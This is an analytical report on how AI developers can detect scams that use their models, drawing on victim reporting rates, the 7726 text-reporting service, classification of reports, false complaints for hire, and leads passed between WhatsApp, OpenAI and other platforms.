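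*Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (Carr, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 204 people and found a similar preference for companies over the authorities. Participants described 411 incidents and had reported 31% of them. Fraud reports went mostly to financial institutions (62%), while 14% went to the police. An AI developer that wants to hear from fraud victims may therefore learn more from banks than from police records.

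When Carr and colleagues asked people why they had not reported, the most common answers were that the incident wasn't serious enough (24%), that they did not know where to report it (22%) and that reporting would not help (20%). Only 3% mentioned embarrassment, though people may be too embarrassed to admit that in a survey. In *International Students and Scams* (2025), many of the students who had not reported said it had never occurred to them or they did not know whom to tell.

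Low reporting rates make the total harm very uncertain. Americans reported just over $12bn in fraud losses in 2024, but the true figure could be as high as $195.9bn, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). For people aged 60 and over, the FTC estimates that losses in 2025 were between $13.5bn and $119.5bn, according to Novak's *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (2026).

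Estimates of total losses depend heavily on the assumed reporting rate. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, assumes that 14% of victims report to law enforcement, so it multiplies the losses reported to the FBI by 7.1. It notes that a rate of 4% or 5% would raise the multiplier to between 20 and 25.

Using one multiplier for all losses also assumes that people who lose $100,000 are as likely to report as people who lose $50. This matters because a few victims account for most of the money. Among older Americans who reported fraud in 2025, 6% had lost $100,000 or more, and their losses made up 70% of the total, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). The FTC acknowledges that under-reporting "is not well understood", particularly for large losses.

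### Who is targeted, who notices and who reports

Reports are an unreliable way for a developer to compare how badly different groups are affected, because some groups may under-report more than others. A group may send few reports because offenders rarely target it, because its members don't notice the fraud, or because they notice and don't report it. A developer cannot tell which explanation is right from complaint data alone.

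Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, separated actual harm from willingness to complain by comparing where companies' victims lived with where complaints about those companies came from. Raval, an economist at the FTC, used nine of the agency's legal cases in which it had obtained the companies' customer records and so knew who the victims were. The cases ranged from about 1,800 victims to more than 12 million.

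**Who is targeted.** Two of the companies took money from people who had applied for payday loans, which are small, expensive short-term loans. Their victims were 2.6 and 2.9 times as common per person in majority-Black areas as nationwide. This is a real difference in harm, and a developer would want to see it in its data.

**Who notices.** One of these companies typically took only $30 to $40, which a victim could easily miss on a bank statement. Many people who notice something wrong also fail to recognise it as a crime. In the survey by Carr and colleagues, only 50% of participants initially called themselves victims of cybercrime, but 91% reported at least one incident after seeing a list of examples. Even an easy form will collect few reports of scams that never become obvious to their victims.

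Raval found that as the Black share of an area's population rises from 0% to 100%, complaints per victim fall by 61%, after adjusting for differences such as income, age and education. For the Hispanic share, the fall is 43%. Some victims may not complain because they never noticed the fraud, so Raval looked separately at three cases with average losses above $2,000, where victims almost certainly knew that something had gone wrong. The gaps were still large, at 80% for the Black share and 47% for the Hispanic share.

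Raval also tested whether distrust of government explained the difference, but complaints to the Better Business Bureau, which is not part of the government, showed similar gaps. Raval thinks a broader lack of trust in society is a more likely explanation, though the evidence is limited. The FTC's easier form did not close the gaps either. If anything, complaints rose less among Black and Latino consumers than among white and Asian consumers.

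These results describe areas, and individuals within them may behave differently. Anderson surveyed victims directly and found that Latinos were less likely to complain, but the overall differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant. Anderson also counted complaints to anyone, including the seller, so the two studies may not conflict.

Reporting rates differ widely between groups of employees, even when they can report an email with one click. In the study by Lain and colleagues, staff who used computers for a wide range of office work reported 22% of the simulated phishing emails they received. Shop staff and others who mainly used one specialised program reported only 7.6%, the lowest rate of any group, and were also the most likely to fall for the emails.

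The bias also differs between channels. In another paper, Raval found that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles complaints about financial products, hears much more from Black and college-educated areas than the FTC or the Better Business Bureau does. A developer that relied on a single channel would undercount victims in the areas that report to it less.

### Ranking harms by the number of reports

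Suppose an AI developer decides whether to work first on detecting fake online shops or fake job offers by comparing how many victim reports it receives about each. The figures below are invented, but the low reporting rate for job seekers is realistic. In *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026), only 3 of 37 people who had encountered a job scam reported it to any authority or platform.

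| | Online shoppers | Job seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Actual victims | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of victims who notice | 80% | 50% |
| Share of those who then report | 20% | 8% |
| Reports received | 160 | 80 |

The developer receives twice as many reports from shoppers as from job seekers, although twice as many job seekers are victims. It would probably work on fake shops first. If its new detector then missed most fake job offers, the developer would receive few complaints from job seekers and have little reason to reconsider.

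Reweighting can correct this by dividing the number of reports by the share of victims who report. For shoppers, that share is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and 160 ÷ 0.16 gives the true figure of 1,000. For job seekers, it is 0.5 × 0.08, or 4%, and 80 ÷ 0.04 gives 2,000.

Raval applied a similar correction to fraud complaints from across the United States in 2015. The raw complaint rate was only slightly higher in heavily Black areas than elsewhere. After reweighting, the estimated victimisation rate was about 3.5 times as high in entirely Black areas as in areas with no Black residents.

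The correction works only if the reporting rates are right. If the developer assumed that 10% of victims in both groups report, it would estimate 1,600 shoppers and 800 job seekers, and the ranking would still be wrong. A survey could help, but people who haven't noticed a fraud can't tell an interviewer about it. If the developer used the 20% and 8% rates from a survey of people who knew they were victims, it would estimate 800 shoppers and 1,000 job seekers, which is the correct order but misses half of the affected job seekers.

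Small errors in the assumed reporting rate also matter more when few people report. If the true rate for job seekers is 4% but the developer believes it is 2%, its estimate is 4,000, double the correct figure. If it believes the rate is 6%, the estimate falls to about 1,300. If a group sends no reports, its estimate stays at zero whatever weight the developer applies.

Raval could calculate weights because the FTC had lists of victims. The same weights may not suit romance or voice-cloning scams, which victims may notice and report at quite different rates. A developer could sometimes measure the reporting rate itself. In the "Date Bait" case, the scammers' daily reports gave OpenAI something like a victim list. If enough of those targets were identifiable, the police could check how many had complained. The result would describe only an operation the developer had already caught, and the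 developer would have to share the names of people who may not want anyone to know they were deceived.

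## The 7726 text-message service: sorting 1.35 million reports

Forwarding a text to 7726 was by far the most effective reporting route that Sun and colleagues tested. People also don't have to find the right organisation, because the number is the same for every scam, whichever company the sender imitates. The phone networks then have to work out what each forwarded text is.

### Two ways to report a text

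Mobile operators in the UK, the United States, Canada and New Zealand run the service, whose number spells SPAM on a phone keypad. In *What to do about a scam call, text or message* (2026), the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, explains that people can report a text by forwarding it to 7726 free of charge or by using the report button in their phone's messaging app. Ofcom suggests doing both where possible, so that the phone company and the app's provider can each act.

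A forwarded text does not show who sent it, so the service asks the reporter for the sender's number or name. The button sends this automatically. Both methods give the operator the text, the time and any web address in the message, but the operator learns who sent a forwarded text only if the reporter answers.

On Android phones, the reporting button appears only if the sender is not in the user's contacts or the message looks suspicious to Google, according to Vodafone's *How do I report phishing and spam texts?* By the time a romance scammer asks for money, the victim may well have saved the number. The conversation may also have moved to WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal, and people usually can't forward messages from those apps to 7726. The service is therefore much more likely to receive the first message of a long scam than later ones.

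Operators use the reports to monitor scams and update their filters, according to Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers*. By May 2026, the reports had also led to the removal of more than 40,600 scams across 91,000 websites, according to figures from the UK's Report Fraud service in Which?'s *‘I'm a scams expert, and these are my tips for reporting scams’*.

### What people sent in

*An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek, 2025) covers all 1,349,039 reports that one major UK operator received between 7 March and 11 July 2024. About 129,000 concerned phone calls and about 17,000 contained only a web address. The other 1,202,859 were reports of 530,555 unique texts, an average of 2.3 reports per text. All of these texts had reached someone's phone, so the operator's filters had either missed them or never checked them.

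The national total may be far larger. *Ofcom Consultation on combatting mobile messaging scams*, a submission from the British consumer organisation Which?, gives an estimate of 100 million reported messages in the year to April 2025. The operator in the study was receiving only about 4 million reports a year, perhaps partly because it had not yet connected Apple's report button.

The researchers first sorted the reports by keyword. They set aside texts containing "otp" or "verification code" as one-time passwords, which people sometimes report when they receive a stranger's code by mistake. They used phrases such as "opt out" and "offer ends" to identify spam, meaning unwanted marketing. They kept spam separate from scams, whose senders intend to cause harm.

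They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find more spam and checked links with VirusTotal, which combines the results of over 70 security scanners. If at least one scanner flagged a link, they treated it as malicious and searched the other texts for the same domain.

Finally, they had GPT-4o sort the scams into six types from earlier research. These included fake delivery notices, "Hi Mum/Dad" messages from someone posing as the recipient's child, and "wrong number" messages meant to start a conversation with a stranger. Almost half fitted none of the six, so the researchers changed the prompt to make the model suggest a new type.

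| Category | Texts with a link | Texts without a link | Share of unique texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time passwords | 0 | 7,143 | 1.35% |
| Spam | 164,826 | 21,499 | 35.12% |
| Scams | 46,635 | 167,024 | 40.27% |
| Unknown | 123,428 | 0 | 23.26% |

The 40% figure for scams is less certain than it looks, because the method treated texts with and without links differently. If a text had a link that no scanner flagged, and it wasn't spam, the researchers called it unknown. They had no such category for texts without links, so they counted those as scams unless they were spam or contained a password. Some of the texts contained little more than "Hi", which could be the start of a scam or a message sent to the wrong number by mistake.

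The study could also have undercounted scams, since scanners often miss new phishing sites. If every unknown text were a scam, the share of scams would be 63.5%. The uneven treatment also weakens one of the study's main findings, that 78% of the scams had no link. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that scammers are moving away from links, or that operators have become better at blocking them. Both explanations are plausible, but the true percentage of scams without links could be quite a bit lower.

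### New scams are the hardest to sort

To check the sorting, the researchers labelled 384 random texts by hand as passwords, spam or scams. They then sorted another 384 scams by type. A random sample of 384 gives an estimate of a percentage to within about 5 percentage points with 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384).

The sorting had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 88% for spam, 89% for the known scam types and 80% for new ones. For job scams, precision (P) is the share of texts labelled as job scams that really are job scams, and recall (R) is the share of real job scams that receive the label. The formula is F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R). The hand labels had no category for harmless personal messages, so the check could not measure how many of those were mislabelled as scams.

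The researchers identified six new types, the largest of which were job scams (10,935 texts) and fake debts (10,373). GPT-4o named them inconsistently. It labelled job scams as "job/recruitment", "employment", "joboffer" and "jobopportunity", and in 12.3% of cases it gave no new type or answered "Unclear". An analyst who counted these labels would see several small trends instead of one large one. The 80% score is also weak evidence of performance on the rarer types, because a random sample of 384 scams would contain about 20 job scams and only two or three insurance scams. Even with the new types, 44% of the scams remained in "Others".

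New types of scam are the most valuable part of the data for an AI developer. A developer that already knows about fake delivery notices can write its own examples and test its detectors on them, so another thousand delivery texts may add very little. But ten reports of an unfamiliar scam could reveal something its classifiers were never designed to find. So people should regularly read samples from the "Others" pile, even if software sorts everything else.

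The service can tell a developer which scams are reaching people, but not whether its own customers are involved.

### Why victims shouldn't have to name the offence

Many reporting forms avoid some of this work by asking people to choose the type of offence from a list. *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* (Gomez, van Liebergen et al., 2024) examined how well this worked at BitcoinAbuse, a website where people reported Bitcoin addresses used by criminals. Reporters chose one of six types and could describe what had happened. The researchers labelled 19,443 descriptions by hand, covering 43,693 reports, and compared their labels with the reporters' choices.

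Of the reports filed as sextortion, in which someone threatens to release sexual material unless the victim pays, 97.4% were labelled correctly. But 75% of the reports filed as "Ransomware" did not describe abuse, and another 22% described sextortion. Only about 1% came from people whose data an attacker had deleted and offered to return for money. "Ransomware" was the first option on the list, and the researchers suspect that people who weren't sure picked it.

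Much of the junk came from spammers who used the site to advertise or to fill it with rubbish. Just 311 descriptions that reported no abuse appeared in 22,777 reports, more than half of the reports the researchers examined. The proportion of such reports in the whole database is probably lower, because the researchers mostly labelled large groups of similar descriptions, which would include the spammers' repeated texts.

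The researchers then had a language model classify reports from the description alone, first as abuse or not, then into one of four main kinds, then by subtype. On unseen reports, the best version had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.55 for a conventional classifier trained on the hand-labelled descriptions.

A developer's report form should therefore ask what happened and request the original message, leaving the developer to classify the report. The developer should also judge whether the offender used AI, because a compulsory yes-or-no question would produce statistics based on victims' guesses.

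### From one report to a campaign

A single report is more useful if it leads to the rest of the campaign. *PhishLumos* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that starts with one phishing address and looks for related ones.

The system first retrieves past scans of the address. If the page is hidden or gone, the system looks for other traces such as the server's IP address, other domains on that server, the site's security certificate and patterns in how the attacker registers domain names. It then drafts several search rules that might describe the campaign, tries each on a sample of data, and keeps those that find related sites without being too broad. One rule searched for an unusual string of characters in the web address and found 540 more addresses.

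The researchers tested the system on 103 campaigns with 6,020 addresses, which analysts at Japan's national computer emergency team had verified between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated scanners could not retrieve the phishing content directly from 77% of the addresses, but the rules still covered an average of 93% of each campaign's known addresses, and all of them in the median campaign. Each starting address typically took one minute and cost $0.23. When the researchers limited the system to a single untested rule, instead of letting it try several, median coverage fell from 100% to 2.2%.

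The system also found 77,391 addresses that were not in the original data. At least one scanner on VirusTotal later flagged 80.5% of them. Chiba and colleagues think the rest are phishing sites that the scanners missed, but some could be harmless. A check against a list of popular websites found no mistakes, though such a list is unlikely to include a small business that shares a server with an attacker.

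The researchers report that the system identified campaigns a median of eight days before the analysts verified them. But its language model dates from April 2025, after the last campaign in the data, so they reconstructed this lead from historical records. Some of those records may not have existed when the first victim could have reported. A live trial would probably show a shorter lead.

A link reported to 7726 could start a search like this, but ideally the operator would run it. To protect personal information, the operator in the study by Agarwal and colleagues gave the researchers only each link's domain name. The string that led to 540 more phishing addresses might have been in the part of the link that the operator removed.

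Texts without links require other clues, such as the sender's number or similar wording. Scammers' numbers stayed active for a median of 48 days, and 490 of the numbers had sent both "Hi Mum/Dad" and "wrong number" texts. Gomez and colleagues used software to group similar descriptions. An analyst checked 120 of the largest groups and found only 27 of their 18,646 descriptions in the wrong group. Most of these groups came from mass emails that followed a template. Two-thirds of all the descriptions fitted no group, and messages would probably be even harder to group if scammers used a model to reword each one.

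A whole campaign is more useful to a developer than one short text, which might resemble the output of many innocent customers. With a campaign, the developer can look for an account that produced several of the messages.

### Honest mistakes

If the first address in a report was harmless, expanding the report can spread the mistake to other addresses. In *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, Moore and Clayton measured how often people are wrong, using about 200,000 addresses submitted to PhishTank between February and September 2007.

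PhishTank's volunteers, who vote on each site, rejected 3% of submissions overall, 44% of those from people who submitted just once, and 1.2% of those from the most active submitters. Most of the rejected reports seemed to be honest mistakes. Some people sent links from ordinary spam, and others reported different kinds of fraud, such as scams that demand a fee in advance. An AI developer might have a use for these reports, though PhishTank did not.

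Voting took a median of 15 hours and an average of 46 hours to confirm or reject a site. A company whose own staff checked reports confirmed the same ordinary phishing sites about 16 hours earlier on average.

The voters were also sometimes wrong. Moore and Clayton found 39 non-phishing sites that voters had classed as phishing, including eBay's main address, and three phishing sites they had classed as legitimate. PhishTank later reversed all 42 decisions, 12 of which had been unanimous. People who often disagreed with other voters voted on the same sites as each other almost 90 times as often as chance would predict. The most likely explanation is that well-meaning people were making the same mistakes. If several inexperienced people report the same harmless message, their agreement may therefore be weak evidence.

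Public reporting can still find things that automated systems miss. *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security* (Chia and Knapskog, 2012) examines Web of Trust, a service in which users rate websites. A small number of people made a large share of the contributions, as at PhishTank, but the service identified more bad domains than three automated services did.

### Complaints for hire

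Some false reports are deliberate. OpenAI's *Tort Report* (2024) describes a small group of accounts that used its models to write complaints about independent Vietnamese media. The complaints were short and generic, and claimed without evidence that a Facebook post or YouTube video broke the rules. OpenAI closed the accounts. It could not tell whether anyone had submitted the complaints, and the posts it could identify were still online, so the case is evidence of intent more than of effect.

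OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) provides stronger evidence of harm. It reports that YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, a Georgian news outlet, after copyright complaints about three of its videos. Monitori is a member of OCCRP, a network of journalists. A reporter posing as a customer wrote to one of the complainants, who said he had taken the channel down for a client and that his agency charged $3,000 to $5,000. When the reporter revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw the complaints for $380 per video. YouTube restored the channel.

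A lawsuit in Florida describes a similar business, as Van der Sar reports in *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire*. A seller of dog photo books accuses a rival of hiring someone to get its social media accounts banned. The seller says that Meta received six false copyright notices filed in the seller's name, and that the seller's Facebook accounts later drew more than 400 reports for sexually explicit content they did not contain. No court has tested these claims. Separately, Meta has sued a man it accuses of using fake reports to get Instagram accounts banned, according to Court Watch.

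Hostile reports should be harder to use against an AI company's customers than against a news channel, because people who want to silence a channel know which one to report, but outsiders rarely know which AI account belongs to a rival. The developer can also check its own records before acting on a report.

But those records would not expose every false report. A travel agency might use a chatbot to write an advertisement and then publish it. A competitor could copy the advertisement, claim to have received it from a scammer, and report it to the developer. The developer may find the right session and still wrongly suspect the agency. The developer therefore needs evidence of how someone used the text as well as where it came from. A phone network could help, since it should be able to check whether a standard text message came from the reported number.

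### Defences, and what they cost first-time victims

The simplest defence is to wait until several people have reported the same thing. This would stop many isolated mistakes but give little protection against someone who can arrange 400 complaints. It would also delay action and could exclude victims whose messages are unique. Nobody else will report the letters Clara wrote to Paul. Other evidence, such as a report of the same trading site or bank account, would support his story better than a second copy of the letters.

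Another defence is to give more weight to people whose past reports were accurate. But an attacker could build a good record on PhishTank by voting "yes" every time, because 97% of submissions were genuine. A strict cut-off would also exclude many honest people. Moore and Clayton calculated that ignoring everyone with more than 5% invalid submissions would remove 44% of submitters, but only 5% of the phishing addresses.

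That might be acceptable for PhishTank, where a few organisations supplied most of the reports. It would be much worse for a developer that wants to hear from fraud victims, since few of them will report often enough to build a track record. Even among PhishTank's one-time submitters, 56% of reports were valid. Past accuracy is better used to decide which reports to read first than which to discard. To rank reports this way, the developer would need the phone network's help, because the 7726 data that researchers received did not identify the reporters.

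Trusted reporters are organisations whose reports are handled faster or more directly. In a trial that began in 2025, the British operator VodafoneThree used information from Barclays, and later from two other banks, to write filters for texts aimed at bank customers. The company says it has blocked more than two million fraudulent texts and increased the number of scam texts it blocks by around 25% (Mobile News, *VodafoneThree blocks two million bank scam texts in anti-fraud trial*). Banks are well suited to being trusted reporters because they know what their genuine messages look like.

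An AI developer could work with banks in a similar way, particularly since many fraud victims already report to them. But victims would have to use a slower route if their bank doesn't take part, or if they lost no money and so have no reason to call a bank. The developer should keep a public form open for them, and read a random sample of the reports submitted there to see what the trusted reporters are missing.

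Appeals are still necessary because none of these defences is reliable enough. Under rules announced in July 2026, British operators must collect information about scams from customers and anti-fraud organisations and block known scam numbers and links, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*. Ofcom's original proposals included a right to challenge, as Comms Council UK's *Ofcom opens consultation proposing new rules* (2025) noted. Social media users in the EU can take disputes over account suspensions to an outside body, according to McCurry's *Social media sites leaving up scam content despite reports* (2026).

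Monitori got its channel back only after losing it. Hearing from the customer before a ban would prevent that kind of harm, but it would also warn a real offender and give them time to continue. Two days' notice is longer than the average phishing attack lasts. The delay would matter less in a long romance scam, unless the victim was about to send money. A developer could suspend the account during the appeal, but even a short suspension could seriously hurt a business that depends on the model, so the developer should first have evidence from its own records.

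A report can be useful without meeting that standard. One message from an unknown person is enough reason to look for related reports, and if the person is mistaken, the search wastes a few minutes. Developers should have stronger evidence before reading a customer's private conversations, and even stronger evidence before closing the account.

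## OpenAI and WhatsApp: a lead passed on by a messaging platform

A lead from another company can be enough to make a developer search its own records. In 2026, after a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI investigated and banned a network of ChatGPT accounts that scammers were using.

### The Poipet network

OpenAI published the case on 31 July 2026. It judged that the accounts very likely originated in Cambodia, probably in or near Poipet, a city that news reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds.

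The network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time, and often blended them. A scammer with a fake dating profile might win someone's trust, then suggest investing in cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as gambling sites offering bonuses, or as police officers demanding fines for serious crimes. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, and to make images of passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and trading screens.

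They also used it to manage staff. Some users wrote advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, accommodation and visas. Others kept records of workers' debts, fines and wage deductions, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances. A lead about a scammer can therefore uncover evidence of other victims, who may be unable to report anything themselves.

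After banning the accounts, OpenAI shared indicators (technical details that can help others recognise the same offenders) with other companies and the authorities, but did not publish them. It estimated from the scammers' messages that the network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. Some conversations mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this and did not know the total losses.

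OpenAI does not say whether WhatsApp's lead came from user reports, what it contained, how long the investigation took, or whether OpenAI's own systems had already flagged any of the accounts. User reports are a plausible source, because WhatsApp encrypts conversations and normally can't read a message unless someone in the chat reports it. But WhatsApp also finds scammers without waiting for complaints. In the first half of 2025 it banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres, some of them before the scammers had used them, according to Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025). The Poipet case is therefore good evidence that a messaging platform can start a successful inquiry, but much weaker evidence that victims can start one.

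### A scam text to the right person

WhatsApp, its parent company Meta, and OpenAI had worked together before. In August 2025, Meta announced that the three had disrupted scams run from a centre in Cambodia. One was a pyramid scheme involving rented scooters. Another began with a text message written by ChatGPT, which led to a WhatsApp chat and then to Telegram, where the scammers asked targets to like TikTok videos. They told targets how much they had "earned", then asked them to deposit money into a cryptocurrency account as their next task. Meta does not say which company alerted the others.

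The investigation probably began when scammers texted an OpenAI investigator. Two months before Meta's announcement, OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) described what appears to be the same operation, with the same route from text message to WhatsApp to Telegram and a company called Lightning Shared Scooter Co. The scammers had texted an apparently random set of UK mobile numbers, including the investigator's. The Decoder reported that OpenAI discovered the operation by accident through this text.

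The investigator received the message like any other recipient, but knew what to do with it. The usefulness of a report also depended on which message someone reported. ChatGPT had generated the first text, but the WhatsApp message that followed did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so a search for its wording would probably have found nothing. The names of the fake employers were a better clue, because they appeared in many of the network's ChatGPT conversations. When OpenAI tried to assess the harm, outside reports and chats in which "employees" demanded refunds together indicated that at least some people had paid.

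This kind of luck helps some victims more than others. The network also worked in Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole, and an OpenAI investigator is much less likely to receive a scam text in Kinyarwanda than in English.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a second case in which an investigator received one of a series of scam texts. The texts went to American numbers and invited people to WhatsApp groups where about six accounts were discussing investments. The scammers controlled all of the accounts and had translated the whole discussion from Chinese in a single block. After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them, and the investigator received one of these too.

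### What a platform can add to a victim's report

Suppose Paul and nine other people report the WhatsApp number that "Clara" used. None of them suspects AI, and each report on its own could have come from someone whose relationship ended badly. WhatsApp can see that all ten reports concern the same number, and perhaps that somebody registered thirty similar accounts from the same device. It can then send developers the number, any email address, the network addresses the account used and when it used them, and the text that people reported. Each developer can check its own records, so Paul doesn't have to guess which model the scammer used.

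An identifier that the scammer used on both services can directly link their activity on each. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described a group of accounts involved in phishing and malware. At least one of the ChatGPT accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Anyone who received those messages would have had the address needed to find the account.

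Network addresses are weaker evidence because many people can share one through a VPN. Suppose 2,000 innocent ChatGPT accounts use the same VPN address as a scammer. WhatsApp gives the developer five times when the scammer was on WhatsApp, and the scammer was also using ChatGPT at each of those times. If each innocent account has a 10% chance of being active at each time, independently of the other times, the expected number active at all five is 2,000 × 0.1⁵, or 0.02, so the scammer's account would almost certainly be the only match. But if the chance is 30%, perhaps because the VPN's customers work similar hours, about five innocent accounts would also match (2,000 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 4.9), and the developer would need other evidence before reading anyone's conversations.

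Developers can also pass information back to other companies. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts used in a romance scam and shared its findings, and that Meta had then traced the activity to what seemed to be a newly established compound in Cambodia. In another case from the same report, a tip from an unnamed industry partner led OpenAI to accounts possibly linked to North Korean hackers. While asking ChatGPT for help with their code, the users revealed web addresses that hosted malware unknown to security companies. OpenAI submitted the addresses to a scanning service, and several security products now detect the malware.

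A platform can also pass leads to the police, who have powers that platforms and developers lack. Meta removed 150,000 scam accounts in an operation with Thai police, according to Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026). During a similar operation the previous December, authorities issued six arrest warrants.

But a platform may not want to find every scammer. Meta projected that 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents seen by Reuters and described in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. This conflict of interest is probably weaker for scams that arrive as private WhatsApp messages, since the sender isn't buying advertising. A developer that relied on Meta's leads might still receive fewer leads about scams that begin with a paid advertisement.

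### How the inquiries began

The table lists ten fraud cases that OpenAI and Anthropic published between February 2025 and September 2026. It is not a complete list of their fraud cases.

| Developer | Case | Published | How the inquiry began |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Suspected online scam from Cambodia | February 2025 | Outside lead: Meta |
| OpenAI | Romance and investment scam using posts about golf | February 2025 | Not stated |
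| OpenAI | Fake job applicants, possibly linked to North Korea | February 2025 | Not stated |
| OpenAI | "Wrong Number" | June 2025 | Outside lead: text to an investigator |
| OpenAI | Fake WhatsApp investment groups | October 2025 | Not stated, though an investigator received a text |
| OpenAI | Invented investment experts, Cambodia | October 2025 | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Scam centre in Myanmar | October 2025 | Not stated |
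| OpenAI | Investment scam from Nigeria | October 2025 | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Poipet network | July 2026 | Outside lead: WhatsApp |
| Anthropic | Network of dating apps | September 2026 | Not stated |

Three of the ten inquiries began with outside leads. Neither company explicitly credits its own detection for any of the other seven, but that doesn't mean its detection failed. A company that finds activity itself may write only that it "identified" or "discovered" it, and the same words could describe activity found after a tip.

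In its September 2026 report, Anthropic does not explain how it noticed the dating-app network, the only fraud case included, but it is more specific about other kinds of misuse. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from cyberattacks to biological research. In four of the six weapons cases, Anthropic says it found the activity through internal investigations into suspected weapons development. One biological case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible.

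Customers of those apps might have provided an early lead. The operators mixed in about one real person for every three AI personas to make the video calls that Claude could not. Their software tracked which customers had begun to suspect a bot. It also hid the outside payment system while Apple and Google reviewed the apps, and gave the apps different internal names to make them harder to link. An app store that compared complaints across the apps might still have noticed the connection. In the end, Anthropic passed identifying details to Apple and Google.

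The three-in-ten figure covers only cases the companies chose to publish, so it is not a detection rate. Anthropic describes its selection as the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks of all kinds between February 2024 and October 2025, but that total excludes cases it kept private and misuse that nobody found. The companies may also prefer to credit partners, because this encourages further sharing, and to keep quiet about their own methods, because disclosing them could help offenders. Both preferences would make outside leads look more common than they are.

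A more useful figure would be the number of leads a developer receives from each source in a year, along with the share that result in action. The developer should also count how often it had already flagged the account before the lead arrived. If it had flagged nine out of ten, the leads would add little beyond confirmation and perhaps a faster response.

All such leads depend on offenders using models that a company hosts. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted that by the following year offenders would run models on their own machines, where developers could not monitor them. Some now do, but the Poipet scammers and the dating-app studio were still using hosted models in 2026.

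### Standing exchanges of fraud signals

The leads in these cases seem to have passed directly between companies that already knew each other. A standing exchange instead lets many organisations share signals continuously through one system. Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* surveyed twelve private-sector exchanges in the United States, only four of which covered several industries. One of the four is Meta's Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange, through which Meta trades signals with banks, retailers and phone networks.

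Another is the Global Signal Exchange (GSE), which launched in January 2025. Its founders are Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) and Oxford Information Labs, a British research company. The exchange relies on evidence that others gather. According to Global Signal Exchange (2025), it combines data from many sources, lets each source control how its data is shared, and allows trusted users to report that a site is gone or a listing was wrong.

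Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which all develop AI models, have joined the Global Signal Exchange (GSE). They also run email services, social networks or online shops, where they can use fraud signals for other purposes. It is unclear whether the signals reach the staff who investigate misuse of the models. GovTech Singapore's *First government agency to join the GSE* (2025) announced the first government member, which shares signals about scam websites in partnership with the Singapore police.

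OpenAI's role is less direct. It joined GASA in December 2025 and promised to contribute to research, an advisory board and work across industries, but GASA's announcement does not mention the GSE. OpenAI also supplies the models for Scam.org, a GASA website where people can check suspicious messages in more than 50 languages. When the site launched, GASA planned to add a reporting service that would feed the GSE (Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2026), and Scam.org has since joined the exchange. Victims' reports may therefore pass through a service built on OpenAI's models without reaching OpenAI's investigators.

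None of these announcements names Anthropic. The company has joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), but the forum deals with terrorist and extremist material.

The GSE shares web addresses, domain names, IP addresses, email addresses "and more", according to Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation that has joined it. In 2026 it added XConnect, which has phone-number data, as Compare the Cloud's *XConnect Joins Global Signal Exchange to Link Telecom and Internet Fraud Intelligence* reported. A developer could check the email and IP addresses against its account records and search its session logs for a scam website's address.

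These fields suit phishing better than romance fraud. If Paul's bank reported the fake trading site, the site's address could go into the exchange, but it would match a session only if someone had entered it into the chatbot or asked for help building the site. Clara's letters don't fit any of the listed fields. Message text also isn't among the seven types of data that Aspen compared across exchanges, which include phone numbers, bank accounts and cryptocurrency addresses. An exchange for American phone networks does share information about suspected scam texts, and a developer might learn more from that.

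The most visible figure the GSE publishes is its size, which grew from 40 million web addresses and domains at launch to 1.2 billion signals in 2026. Lucien Taylor, one of its founders, told SecurityBrief US that this many signals are meaningful "only if partners can act on them". The best published evidence of action is a GSE case study, reported by Mobile Europe, in which partners started from four web addresses and 87 email addresses and uncovered a network of nearly 50,000 accounts and 5,000 copies of bank websites. The result is impressive, but one success that the GSE chose to publish cannot show how often signals lead to results.

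Regular figures can be published. Lantern, an exchange that technology companies use to combat child sexual exploitation, releases totals every year. In 2025 its members shared nearly a million signals, which contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. That is roughly eight actions per hundred signals, though a single signal can lead to several actions, or to none until a later year.

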